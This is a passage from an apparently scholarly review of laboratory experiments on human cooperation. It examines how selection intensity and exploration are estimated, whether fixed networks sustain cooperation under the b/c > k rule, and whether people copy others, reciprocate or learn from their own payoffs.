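| Defector, €1.00 less | 23% | 14% | 36% |
| Defector, €0.40 less | 38% | 23% | 43% |
| Cooperator, €0.10 more | 53% | 54% | 67% |
| Cooperator, €0.40 more | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Cooperator, €1.00 more | 77% | 69% | 77% |

The last column shows the switching probabilities from two formulas that combine exploration with imitation. If μ is the exploration rate of cooperators or defectors, the formula for that group is

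p = μ + (1 − μ) × (value of the separate curve).

In the preprint, these formulas count exploration twice. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the separate curves to all switches by players who had someone to copy, and they acknowledge that some of these switches were exploration, so adding μ counts it again. For defectors, the combined formula never gives a switching probability below 25 per cent, although the curve fitted to their behaviour gives 14 per cent at a payoff gap of one euro.

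The totals also rule out the combined formulas. The 240 players made 1,569 cooperative choices in rounds 1 to 24, 168 of them in round 1. Even if every payoff gap had been as large as the grid allows, the formulas would imply at least 1,516 cooperative choices in rounds 2 to 25. At least 115 players, or 48 per cent, would then have had to cooperate in the last round, compared with an average of 25 per cent in rounds 2 to 24. A modeller can avoid the problem by using the separate curves when a neighbour has chosen differently and the exploration rate only when none has.

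### Two meanings of weak selection pressure

People may fail to imitate their best neighbour because they respond only slightly to payoff differences (low β) or because they change their behaviour without regard to anyone's payoff (high exploration). The phrase "weak selection pressure" can refer to either. Masuda's figure of "about 30%" from this experiment summarises how often people failed to imitate their best neighbour, so it is not an estimate of β.

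Such failures can be common even if β is infinite. In the simulations that reproduced the decline in cooperation, players either chose at random or copied the best neighbour without fail. Wu and colleagues note that a rule which always follows the direction of the payoff difference has no meaningful weak-selection limit.

The distinction matters because a low β only slows the loss of cooperators, while exploration keeps bringing them back. In a large mixed population, for example, players might compare themselves with a random other player and pick a strategy at random when they explore. A quarter of the population then cooperates in the long run if players explore 7 per cent of the time and otherwise copy a better earner with a probability of 55 per cent. The share is the same if they explore 43 per cent of the time and otherwise always copy the better earner. We therefore cannot distinguish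 these populations by their level of cooperation alone.

Whether β = 1.20 counts as weak depends on the payoff gap and the size of the population. In a mixed population of 16 players with eight cooperators, where everyone plays four games per round for the money in this experiment, defectors earn 48 cents more than cooperators on average. With β = 1.20 and no exploration, the cooperators take over in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if payoffs had no effect. Traulsen and colleagues warn that β is too high for results derived under weak selection to always apply.

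Some modellers use the opposite label for almost the same number. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) sets β = 1 "in line with previous works and lab experiments" and describes this as a high intensity of selection. Players in that model add up their payoffs over all their neighbours, which can make the differences between players' total payoffs large.

Couto and colleagues propose that β measures how rational a learner is. If so, the low estimate means that people learn badly, and it is unclear why they would. In their model, β can evolve. In a prisoner's dilemma with nearly the same relative payoffs as in the experiment, players with a higher β earn more, and β rises without limit. In a snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, a less responsive learner can earn more than its opponent because the opponent tends to cooperate.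 In one example, a player with β = 5 earns 0.86 on average and an opponent with β = 15 earns 0.52. A low β could therefore be useful in some situations outside the laboratory, but people are unlikely to have acquired it by adapting to the experiment's game.

### Noise or strategy

The term "exploration" labels a switch without explaining why the player made it. Traulsen and colleagues mention that a cooperator among cooperators may defect to collect the highest possible payoff before someone else does, or because she expects to be exploited soon. A defector among defectors may cooperate in the hope that others will follow. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues add that players may deliberately randomise, anticipate their neighbours' next move or consider more than the last round.

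Comparing groups with fixed and reshuffled neighbours provides a partial test of whether people switch to win over particular neighbours. Such attempts make sense only if those neighbours will still be there in the next round, so they should be more common when neighbours are fixed. Grujić and colleagues found no significant difference in exploration between the two versions, so these attempts are unlikely to account for most of the switching. However, people in a reshuffled group of 16 still met each other fairly often and could hope to raise cooperation in the whole group.

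The data provide better evidence against the assumption that random exploration happens at the same rate in every situation. Defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time when no neighbour had cooperated. When at least one neighbour had cooperated, the fitted curve gives only 18 per cent at a gap of 70 cents and 14 per cent at a gap of one euro. If people imitated others and also explored at a constant rate, defectors should have been more likely to switch when they had a cooperator to copy.

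Grujić and colleagues found the same pattern when they ignored payoffs and counted cooperating neighbours. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, and players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. This pattern, which researchers call moody conditional cooperation, appeared in both versions of the experiment. When Grujić and colleagues did not separate players by their own last choice, the number of cooperating neighbours did not predict cooperation. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) also cites the experiment as evidence of conditional cooperation.

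Of the 400 students, none cooperated in every round and only 11 always defected. A model that equates strategies with actions would therefore imply that nearly everyone changed strategy at least once, even if most followed the moody rule throughout.

Grujić and colleagues simulated three rules using parameters fitted to the data: imitation of the best neighbour with random choices, the pairwise comparison rule with exploration, and moody conditional cooperation. Under all three, cooperation was as common with fixed neighbours as with reshuffled ones. The arrangement of neighbours mattered only when players imitated the best neighbour and never explored. The high rate of exploration is therefore at least as important as the value of β in determining whether cooperators can form lasting clusters.

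### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

β can be positive even when people don't compare payoffs. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little, so the gap between her payoff and a defecting neighbour's tends to be large. If she defects because few others cooperated, the fitted curve rises with the payoff gap even though she never looked at anyone else's earnings. Experimenters can address this by varying what players see.

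Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel measured how strongly payoffs guide people's choices in an experiment published in 2007, with players on a circle and in groups. According to *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, some players saw each neighbour's payoff, while others saw only the average payoffs of the cooperators and defectors around them. Behaviour did not differ between the two versions. Grujić and colleagues cite the results as a sign that naive imitation may be negligible. But players in both versions could see whether cooperators or defectors were doing better, so they could have imitated success.

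In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), Jelena Grujić and Tom Lenaerts had 144 participants play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids. All of them saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' payoffs. In each game, two cooperators earned 5 points each, two defectors earned 1 point each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 6 points. Each point was worth 2 cents. The table shows the switching probabilities implied by their regression.

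| Neighbours' payoff relative to the player's | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points less | 20% | 10% |
| 10 points less | 24% | 18% |
| Equal | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points more | 35% | 44% |
| 20 points more | 41% | 60% |

Seeing payoffs made people respond more strongly to the gap in payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as imitation of more successful neighbours, but note that it could also be an emotional reaction to earning less. Their regression treats every decision as independent, although the participants formed only nine groups, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the very small p-value suggests.

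The slope was 0.026 per point for participants who could not see their neighbours' payoffs, about 41 per cent of the 0.064 for those who could. Participants who could not see them may have guessed that defecting neighbours were earning more, or they may have responded only to their neighbours' choices and their own earnings. If the same share of Traulsen and colleagues' estimate of 1.20 had nothing to do with visible payoffs, only about 0.7 of it would measure the response to those payoffs.

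Other studies give less support to the idea that people compare payoffs. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), whose authors include Traulsen, examined three experiments on grids and found no significant evidence for imitating the best or for the pairwise comparison rule. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) proposes that people instead judge a choice by whether it earned them as much as they aspired to, which requires no knowledge of other people's earnings. The 2020 experiment does not establish whether every player compares payoffs, but it is the only one of these studies that compared people who saw their neighbours' payoffs with people who did not. Participants showed the moody pattern in both versions of that experiment, so we cannot infer from the pattern alone whether people compare payoffs.

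### Comparing the estimates

The two grid experiments give quite different values of β per euro. The values look more similar when the unit is the amount a player earned in a round when they and all four neighbours cooperated, which was €1.20 in the older experiment and €0.40 in the newer one.

| Data | β per euro | β per round of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, single curve | 1.2 | 1.4 |
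| Traulsen and colleagues, cooperators only | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Traulsen and colleagues, defectors only | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, payoffs shown | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, payoffs hidden | 1.3 | 0.5 |

People may respond to the size of a payoff gap relative to the stakes of the game, rather than to the amount in euros. Two experiments cannot establish this, particularly since the researchers fitted different equations. If it is true, a modeller should use laboratory estimates of β expressed per unit of typical payoff, and values around 1 on that scale would be reasonable when people can see what others earn. The comparison does not justify using an unscaled β of 1 in a model whose payoffs run into the tens.

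*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) provides an estimate from outside the university laboratory, using public goods games in 134 Honduran villages. The researchers classed contributions as high or low and fitted an imitation model to how people moved between the two from round 1 to round 10. They estimated an imitation intensity of 0.50 and a "tilt" of −0.51 against high contributions. The tilt replaces a measured payoff difference, so 0.50 is not a value per unit of money, and the fit does not test whether the villagers responded to earnings. The fit is also a weak test of the model, because the probabilities of staying high and staying low describe all the movement, and the model has two parameters to match those two numbers. Even so, it did not fully reproduce how persistent low contributions were.

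*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the pairwise comparison rule in another way. It calculates how often players in a model with given values of β and μ would choose an unsafe action in the long run, and compares this with how often people did so in each version of the experiment. This tests the model's overall prediction but cannot determine β, because stronger selection with more exploration can produce the same average as weaker selection with less. To separate the two, researchers need to know what each person saw before deciding and what they then did.

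## Whether fixed networks sustain cooperation

On the 4 × 4 grid, cooperation fell as fast with fixed neighbours as with reshuffled ones. Theorists had reason to expect fixed neighbours to help. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square lattice who copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, and cooperators survived by forming clusters. A cooperator inside a cluster receives help from all her neighbours, while defectors can exploit only the cooperators at its edge. Theorists call this network reciprocity. In later models, the effect depended heavily on details such as the update rule, so experimenters needed a precise prediction to test.

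### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, supplied one in 2006. In their model, everyone has k neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. At every step a random player dies, and the neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. This is called death–birth updating. In the cultural reading, a player drops her strategy and takes over a neighbour's, with a preference for neighbours who earned more. If selection is weak and the population is much larger than k, selection favours cooperation when

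b/c > k.

"Favours" here means only that a single cooperator among N players takes over the population with a probability above 1/N, the chance she would have if payoffs had no effect. In a population of 100, the probability need only exceed 1 per cent.

The reason is easiest to see on a ring, where k = 2. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors. A cooperator inside the block earns 4 and the one at the edge earns 1. The defector at the edge earns 3 and those further in earn nothing. If the cooperator at the edge dies, her two neighbors compete for her place, a cooperator with 4 against a defector with 3. If the defector at the edge dies, a cooperator with 1 competes against a defector with 0. The cooperator at the edge earns less than the defector beside her, but the two never compete for the same place. Cooperators have the advantage in both contests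 whenever b is more than 2c.

With more neighbours, clusters break into irregular pieces, so Ohtsuki and colleagues had to use an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours. In this approximation, a cooperator competing for an empty place has on average one more cooperator among her other neighbours than a competing defector. That extra neighbour adds b to her payoff and cooperating subtracts ck, so she has the advantage if b > ck. Simulations with 100 and 500 players agreed well with the rule.

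### When players compare themselves with a neighbour

The advantage disappears under the pairwise comparison rule, in which a player compares her own payoff with that of one random neighbour. On the ring, only the two players at the border have a neighbour with a different strategy to copy, and they now compare payoffs with each other. The defector has 3 and the cooperator 1. The defector is ahead by 2c whatever the size of the benefit, so the cluster tends to shrink.

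*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) extended this to networks where each individual has more neighbours. The table gives the conditions for large populations under weak selection.

| Update rule | Who competes | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | The neighbours of an empty place | b/c > k |
| Imitation | A player and all her neighbours | b/c > k + 2 |
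| Birth–death | Everyone, for the chance to replace a random neighbour | Never |
| Pairwise comparison | A player and one random neighbour | Never |

The update rule therefore determines whether we should expect a fixed network to sustain cooperation. Death–birth updating assumes that players ignore their own payoffs, which is odd for people who see those payoffs on a screen. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a pairwise comparison rule to their data, and according to *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, such comparisons are closer to its participants' behaviour than other forms of imitation. If people do imitate this way, the evidence that they imitate is also a reason to doubt that fixed networks help them cooperate, at least under weak selection.

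The threshold also changes if some players reconsider their strategy more often than others. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, a theoretical paper from 2024, finds that the threshold is close to the average number of neighbours when everyone updates equally often, and lower when players with many neighbours update less often than those with few.

### Lattices with hundreds of players

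Clusters have little room to form among sixteen players. Grujić and colleagues ran a larger experiment in Madrid in 2010, placing 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 10. Anyone who met a defector earned nothing. Economists call this game a weak prisoner's dilemma because cooperating with a defector pays no less than defecting. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled ones and 58 with new fixed neighbours.

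Cooperation began above 50 per cent and settled at around 20 per cent after about 25 rounds. It stayed there when neighbours were reshuffled. When neighbours were fixed again, it restarted at 32 per cent and soon fell back to about 20 per cent. Grujić and colleagues also simulated players who imitated their best neighbour on the same lattice with the same payoffs. Cooperation either vanished or became almost universal, depending on the starting positions, and never settled near the level in the experiment.

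Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) used the same relative payoffs with 1,229 players in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 players on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played in an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the kind of network on which cooperation had done especially well in many models. Cooperation followed nearly the same path in both networks, falling from about 60 per cent to 40 and then drifting to around 30 over 51 rounds. People with many neighbours cooperated about as often as people with few.

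With these payoffs, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for death–birth updating predicts a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, with cooperators making up 83 per cent of players on the lattice with four neighbours and 33 per cent on the one with eight. The first figure is nearly three times the observed level. The second is closer, but the theory also predicts that cooperation will die out when neighbours are reshuffled, and in Madrid it was as common with reshuffled neighbours as with fixed ones.

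Both experiments have a weak control. The same people played the reshuffled rounds after the fixed ones, when many had already learned to defect, so the starting levels of cooperation in the two conditions are not comparable. Different people played the two versions on the 4 × 4 grid, so the lack of a difference there is better evidence, though it comes from smaller networks.

### What players responded to

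Grujić and colleagues first described moody conditional cooperation in the Madrid data. In the last part of the experiment, players who had just cooperated were more likely than not to cooperate again when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected rarely cooperated, however many of their neighbours had done so.

In the last part, 91 of the 169 players were moody conditional cooperators. Another 69 defected more than two thirds of the time, and nine cooperated more than two thirds of the time, whatever their neighbours did. A simulation in which everyone followed the average moody rule reproduced the level of cooperation but not the variation among players in earnings and cooperation rates. A simulation with all the types reproduced both the level and the variation.

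This behaviour can explain why the shape of the network made no difference. If people respond to how many neighbours cooperate and not to how much those neighbours earn, the payoffs within a cluster don't affect which behaviour spreads. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a population without one. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran their experiment partly to test this prediction. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that a different model, in which players balance selfishness against conformity to a norm, reproduces the decline on both of their networks.

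*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* examined the data from the three lattices together. The moody pattern appeared on all of them, and people who cooperated more earned less. On the largest lattice, the fitted line implies that someone who always cooperated would earn less than someone who never did, with a gap equal to half the average player's earnings. Network reciprocity works by protecting cooperators from this loss.

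Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the payoffs people saw did not predict their next choice. Grujić and Lenaerts found that people did respond to the payoffs they saw, but overall cooperation was similar whether or not people could see what their neighbours earned. In one regression, the odds of cooperating were 28 per cent lower when they could.

### Stable cooperation on a ring

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues reported the first experiment in which a fixed network clearly helped cooperation. They suspected that earlier experimenters had used payoffs for which the theory predicts no benefit. Their players sat on a ring and had one, two or three neighbours on each side. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 20, 40 or 60 points. After every round, players saw their neighbours'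 choices and payoffs.

In a laboratory experiment at Yale, 109 participants played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, each with two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Participants kept their positions in seven groups and were reshuffled every round in the other six. Cooperation stayed level in the fixed groups and declined in the reshuffled ones. For a group of eight, the regressions imply that cooperation in the second half of the game was 75 per cent with fixed neighbours and 56 per cent with reshuffled ones. The difference remains significant when each group counts as a single observation (p = 0.03).

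In an online experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Each person had two, four or six neighbours (k), and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, 4 or 6, which gives nine versions with fixed neighbours. For the three versions in which b/c is greater than k, the researchers also ran a counterpart with reshuffled neighbours. Four groups played each version. The table shows the level of cooperation that the regressions imply for a group of 24.

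| Version | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, b/c above k | 65% | 53% |
| Fixed neighbours, b/c equal to k or below | 61% | 36% |
| Reshuffled neighbours, b/c above k | 61% | 42% |

Even where b/c exceeded k in fixed networks, cooperation fell at first, but it was stable from round 9 on. It kept falling in the other versions. Because these included reshuffled groups with the same payoffs, the ratio by itself does not explain the result. When the regression for the last round also includes b/c, the difference between fixed groups above and below the threshold shrinks but remains significant (p = 0.047).

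That regression does not include the number of neighbours. Two of the three successful versions had k = 2, so part of the difference could come from having few neighbours, or from cooperators giving up fewer points in total (20 with two neighbours, 60 with six).

### Checking the earlier experiments

The payoffs on the 4 × 4 grid fit the model exactly. With b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, two cooperators earn 20 cents each, a cooperator who meets a defector loses 10, the defector gains 30, and two defectors get nothing. Traulsen and colleagues added 10 cents to each of these amounts. The ratio of b to c is 3 and everyone had four neighbours, so the rule predicts no benefit from the network, which is consistent with their null result.

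Other payoffs do not always split into a benefit and a cost. Rand and colleagues use a general form, in which b/c is replaced by

(R + T − P − S) / (P + T − R − S).

The payoffs in Madrid give a ratio of 17/3, or 5.7, which is less than the eight neighbours each player had. The ratio was also too low in the games of Suri and Watts and in most of the others that Rand and colleagues checked. The large lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues does satisfy the rule, with a ratio of 5.7 and four neighbours. So does the grid of Grujić and Lenaerts, who chose their payoffs for that purpose. With a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, they expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. Instead, it fell from 50 to about 30 per cent within roughly ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that the rule may need revision, though they also cite a 2018 experiment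 by Li and colleagues as confirming it.

But the rule assumes a population much larger than k, and 16 players are not many more than four. In a small network a player competes with a large part of the population that benefits from her help. If each of N players has k neighbours, the exact threshold for a single cooperator under death–birth updating and weak selection is

k × (N − 2) / (N − 2k).

*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* covers such networks with any starting arrangement of cooperators. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the threshold is 7 rather than 4.

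| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c or equivalent | Threshold at this size | Was cooperation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | No |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7.0 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | Yes |
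| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes |

(Rand and colleagues tested stability for the three online versions together.) On this count, the experiment designed to meet the rule did not, and the large lattice is the only remaining exception in the table.

Rand and colleagues give two reasons to discount the result from the large lattice. The first is that it was a single network and so provides only one independent observation. This is not a strong objection, because cooperation fell from 60 to 30 per cent among 625 people, most of whom were too far apart to influence each other much. The second is that the players were high-school students, who may have experimented more than adults. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* describes them as final-year pupils aged 17 and 18, so they were hardly younger than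 the first-year students in other experiments.

Spontaneous switching matters in the theory because a cooperator who defects for no reason breaks up her cluster. On a large square lattice, a ratio of 5.7 is enough to sustain cooperation only if players switch spontaneously less than about 5 per cent of the time. In the data of Traulsen and colleagues, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched 28 per cent of the time. In the online experiment of Rand and colleagues, they switched 14.1 per cent of the time where b/c was at or below k, but only 5.1 per cent where it was above. Cooperation may therefore have failed on the large lattice because people switched too often.

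The same correction creates a problem for the successful experiment. Rand and colleagues calculate that switching at 5.1 per cent raises the threshold to about 3.4 with two neighbours and 5.0 with four, both below the ratios they used. But their formula for four neighbours assumes a network without closed loops. On their ring, many of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and the same theory then puts the four-neighbour threshold near 12. The ratio is still above the threshold in the versions with two neighbours, but not in the one with four.

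It is also doubtful that the switching rate is a separate condition. Players doing well among cooperators have little reason to experiment, so a low rate may result from successful cooperation. Rand and colleagues suggest that players on the 4 × 4 grid switched so often because they correctly judged that cooperation would not work there.

### Reciprocity between fixed neighbours

People may also fulfil the prediction for reasons that have nothing to do with copying successful neighbours. Fixed neighbours meet again, so Anna can cooperate in order to keep Ben cooperating. Suppose that each player's chance of cooperating rises in proportion to the share of her neighbours who cooperated, and that it is higher by s when all of them did than when none did. Anna is one of Ben's k neighbours, so her cooperation raises his chance by s/k. She has k such neighbours and can expect s additional acts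 of cooperation in the next round, worth s × b. Cooperating costs her ck. It pays for itself within one round if

b/c > k/s.

If neighbours respond fully (s = 1), this is the same condition as the rule for networks. Real responses are weaker, which raises the threshold, but they can last for several rounds, which lowers it. Either way, cooperation is easier to sustain with a high ratio and few neighbours, and reshuffling removes the incentive.

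Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation declined in earlier experiments that also kept people's neighbours fixed. But most of those experiments had low b/c ratios and four or more neighbours, so one would expect reciprocity to fail in them too. Rand and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility. When b/c exceeds k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. People who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would then continue in exactly the versions where cooperation was stable.

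The way cooperators clustered also fits these explanations better than it fits the theory. Under weak selection, clusters form because neighbours copy each other, whatever the payoffs, and the payoffs only determine whether the clusters grow. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's equations, the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours is higher for cooperators than for defectors by 1/(k − 1), which is 33 percentage points with four neighbours, regardless of b/c. Exploration reduces this gap but does not remove it. In the online experiment, the gap was 14 points where b/c exceeded k and practically zero elsewhere. Neighbours apparently did not copy each other much in the versions where cooperation failed. People who respond to whether cooperation is worthwhile would produce this pattern, because they would form clusters only where it is.

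Clustering also did not make cooperators earn more than defectors. A gap of 14 points returns 85 per cent of the cost of cooperating when b/c = 6, and 57 per cent when b/c = 4. This agrees with the payoffs that Rand and colleagues measured. Where b/c exceeded k, defectors' lead over cooperators was no longer statistically significant, but their estimated payoff was still higher.

Another experiment suggests that reciprocity is strongest in very small groups. Grujić, Eke and Cabrales had groups of two to five people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In pairs, cooperation dipped at first and then rose above 80 per cent, while larger groups behaved quite differently.

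The evidence from the moody pattern is mixed. In Madrid, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated did so more after seeing more cooperation if their neighbours were fixed, but less if their neighbours were reshuffled. Grujić and colleagues interpret this difference as direct reciprocity. On the 4 × 4 grid, however, they also found the moody pattern with reshuffled neighbours, though players there still met each other again fairly often.

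Comparing games with hidden and visible payoffs could show whether imitation or reciprocity sustains cooperation. Players need to know what their neighbours earn to copy the successful ones, but they can reciprocate knowing only what their neighbours did. Grujić and Lenaerts made this comparison, but on a grid where the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was too low for the grid's size. Cooperation is known to last on a ring where each player has two neighbours and b/c = 6. Hiding payoffs there should make cooperation decline if imitation sustains it, but should make little difference if reciprocity does.

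## Why people follow others in these games

Hiding payoffs could show whether people imitate successful neighbours or reciprocate, but Ben might have other reasons to give more after Anna has given more. He might do what others do, or he might have learned that people are more generous than he expected. He might also have ignored Anna's choice and kept giving because he had just earned a good sum. All of these make his contributions rise and fall with hers, but each justifies a different update rule in a model.

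### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What Ben responds to | Distinctive prediction | Rule for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | What others do | He follows even people whose giving does not affect him | Imitation of common behaviour, whatever it pays |
| Reciprocity | What others' giving does for him | He does not follow outsiders or computers | A fixed conditional strategy |
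| Revised beliefs | What he expects others to give | He changes only when his expectations change | A fixed conditional strategy, plus a rule for updating expectations |
| Payoff learning | What he himself has earned | He behaves the same way without knowing that others are involved | Repeating choices that paid well |

If Ben reciprocates or revises his beliefs, his strategy stays the same throughout a session, even though his contributions change. If he learns from his payoffs, his strategy changes, but he does not copy anyone else's.

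If people copy, influence can also reach further than if they reciprocate, because a reciprocator responds only to people whose giving affects him, whereas someone who copies can respond to anyone he observes.

### Conformity and reciprocity

Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005), in *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, used this difference in reach to separate copying, which they call conformity, from reciprocity. They showed some people what a second group had contributed, though those contributions did not affect their earnings. An earlier draft, *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, describes the design. Groups had six members with ten tokens each, and every token in a group's pot paid half a token to each member of that group. One set of 78 people saw only their own group's contributions, while another 78 also saw the second group's.

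The researchers wanted to control what people saw without deceiving them, so they gave everyone 13 tasks and explained that only one was real. The other 12 contained invented contributions. Participants did not know which task was real and would determine their pay, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

In two of the invented tasks, the other five members of the participant's own group had given 9 tokens on average. The second group had given an average of 8.8 tokens in one of these tasks and 0.5 in the other. Someone who only reciprocates should give the same amount both times. Across the set of tasks, Bardsley and Sausgruber found that the second group's behaviour affected how much participants gave, so reciprocity cannot be the only reason people follow others.

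Two earlier experiments had found little or no conformity. Bardsley and Sausgruber suggest that participants in those experiments had too little information about what was normal. In one, they saw only one other person's decision. Bardsley and Sausgruber's own tasks may have made the norm unrealistically clear, because six people rarely all give nearly everything or nearly nothing.

*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* also finds that conformity plays a small part. It attributes about a tenth of conditional cooperation to conformity, a quarter to a dislike of unequal earnings and very little to reciprocity. The remaining two thirds come from other factors, including confusion about the game.

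People who copy can also differ in whom they copy. In an experiment reported in 2015, Pieter van den Berg, Lucas Molleman and Franz Weissing classed people by the information they looked for. Some mainly wanted to know what most others were doing, and some wanted to know which choices had earned the most. The researchers then grouped people with the same interest. In a social dilemma, groups interested in common behaviour cooperated considerably more than groups interested in success. We would expect this if people act on the information they seek, since defectors earn more than the cooperators in their own group. The result also suggests that a single value of β for a whole population may average over people who respond strongly to others' payoffs and people who hardly notice them.

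*Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (Pereda, 2024) models players who ignore payoffs and move towards the distribution of contributions they have just seen. The simulations resembled experiments with 100 people, but not those with 1,000, where the simulated players became far more uniform than the real ones. Pereda concludes that people in these games prefer imitation to profit. The match with the smaller experiments only weakly supports this, because Pereda did not test whether real players would have behaved differently at other payoffs.

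### Beliefs and imperfect matching

Unless conditional cooperators first see what others give, they can respond only to what they think others will give. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured these beliefs separately from people's willingness to cooperate. Their 140 students in Zurich filled in the contribution table described at the beginning and also played ten rounds in reshuffled groups of four. In each round, the students estimated how much the others would give on average, and earned a little extra if their estimate was close. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds.

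Judging by their tables, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders. For each round, the researchers could predict a student's contribution by looking up the student's belief in that student's table, and these predictions correlated with what the students gave. Beliefs also had an effect beyond the one in the tables, so students followed others more closely in the repeated game than their tables implied.

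People's expectations of what others would give moved part of the way towards what they had seen in the previous round. If everyone adjusts their expectations halfway and gives 80 per cent of what they expect others to give, contributions fall steadily. People who all expect 10 units at first give 8. They then expect 9 and give 7.2. Expectations and contributions fall by a tenth every round, and by round 10 people give 3.1 units. If they matched their expectations exactly, they would keep giving 10. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that this imperfect matching causes the decline, and that contributions would fall even without free riders.

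Revised beliefs can also explain how Ben carries Anna's influence to a new group. If Anna gives one unit more, the average that Ben sees among his three partners rises by a third of a unit. In the example, his expectation for the next group then rises by a sixth of a unit and his contribution by about 0.13 units. Fowler and Christakis found a similar effect, about 0.1, when they used the group's total contribution. Ben can pass on Anna's influence just by treating her as evidence of how people behave, without having feelings towards her or changing his strategy.

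### Learning without knowing about the group

Fischbacher and Gächter made sure everyone answered ten control questions correctly, and assumed that their participants understood the game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West questioned this assumption in an experiment published in 2013. Some of their participants did not know that their choices affected anyone else, yet they gave about as much as people playing an ordinary public goods game. When the researchers made it clearer how giving benefited others, people gave less. They suggested that people may contribute because they do not see how their choices affect their earnings, Live Science reported.

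Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, repeated the idea with 216 participants. They told people to put up to 20 coins per round into a virtual "black box" that would return coins according to a formula with an element of chance. The box was actually a public goods game, and the chance element was the other players' contributions. At most five participants described the experiment in terms that could suggest a social situation.

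These players could learn only from their own results, which depend partly on luck. The researchers therefore calculated how much of the possible range of a player's earnings is under that player's own control. If each of N members receives m units for every unit in the pot, this share is

(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m × (N − 1)].

In the standard game with four players and m = 0.4, it is 33 per cent. It is smaller in larger groups and at higher returns, because other players' contributions then hide the cost of one's own.

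| Group size | Return per unit (m) | Share under own control | Contributions after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% of the coins |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Just over 50% |

In the groups with the most control, contributions started at 46 per cent and fell to 15 per cent. The fall cannot be a reaction to free riders, since the players did not know there were any. In the other two versions, players apparently learned nothing on average.

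Burton-Chellew and West then looked for the same pattern in 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions began at 49 per cent of the endowment on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games where players had more control over their earnings. This difference was smaller when players could see their groupmates' earnings, as one would expect if they could learn from others that giving less pays more.

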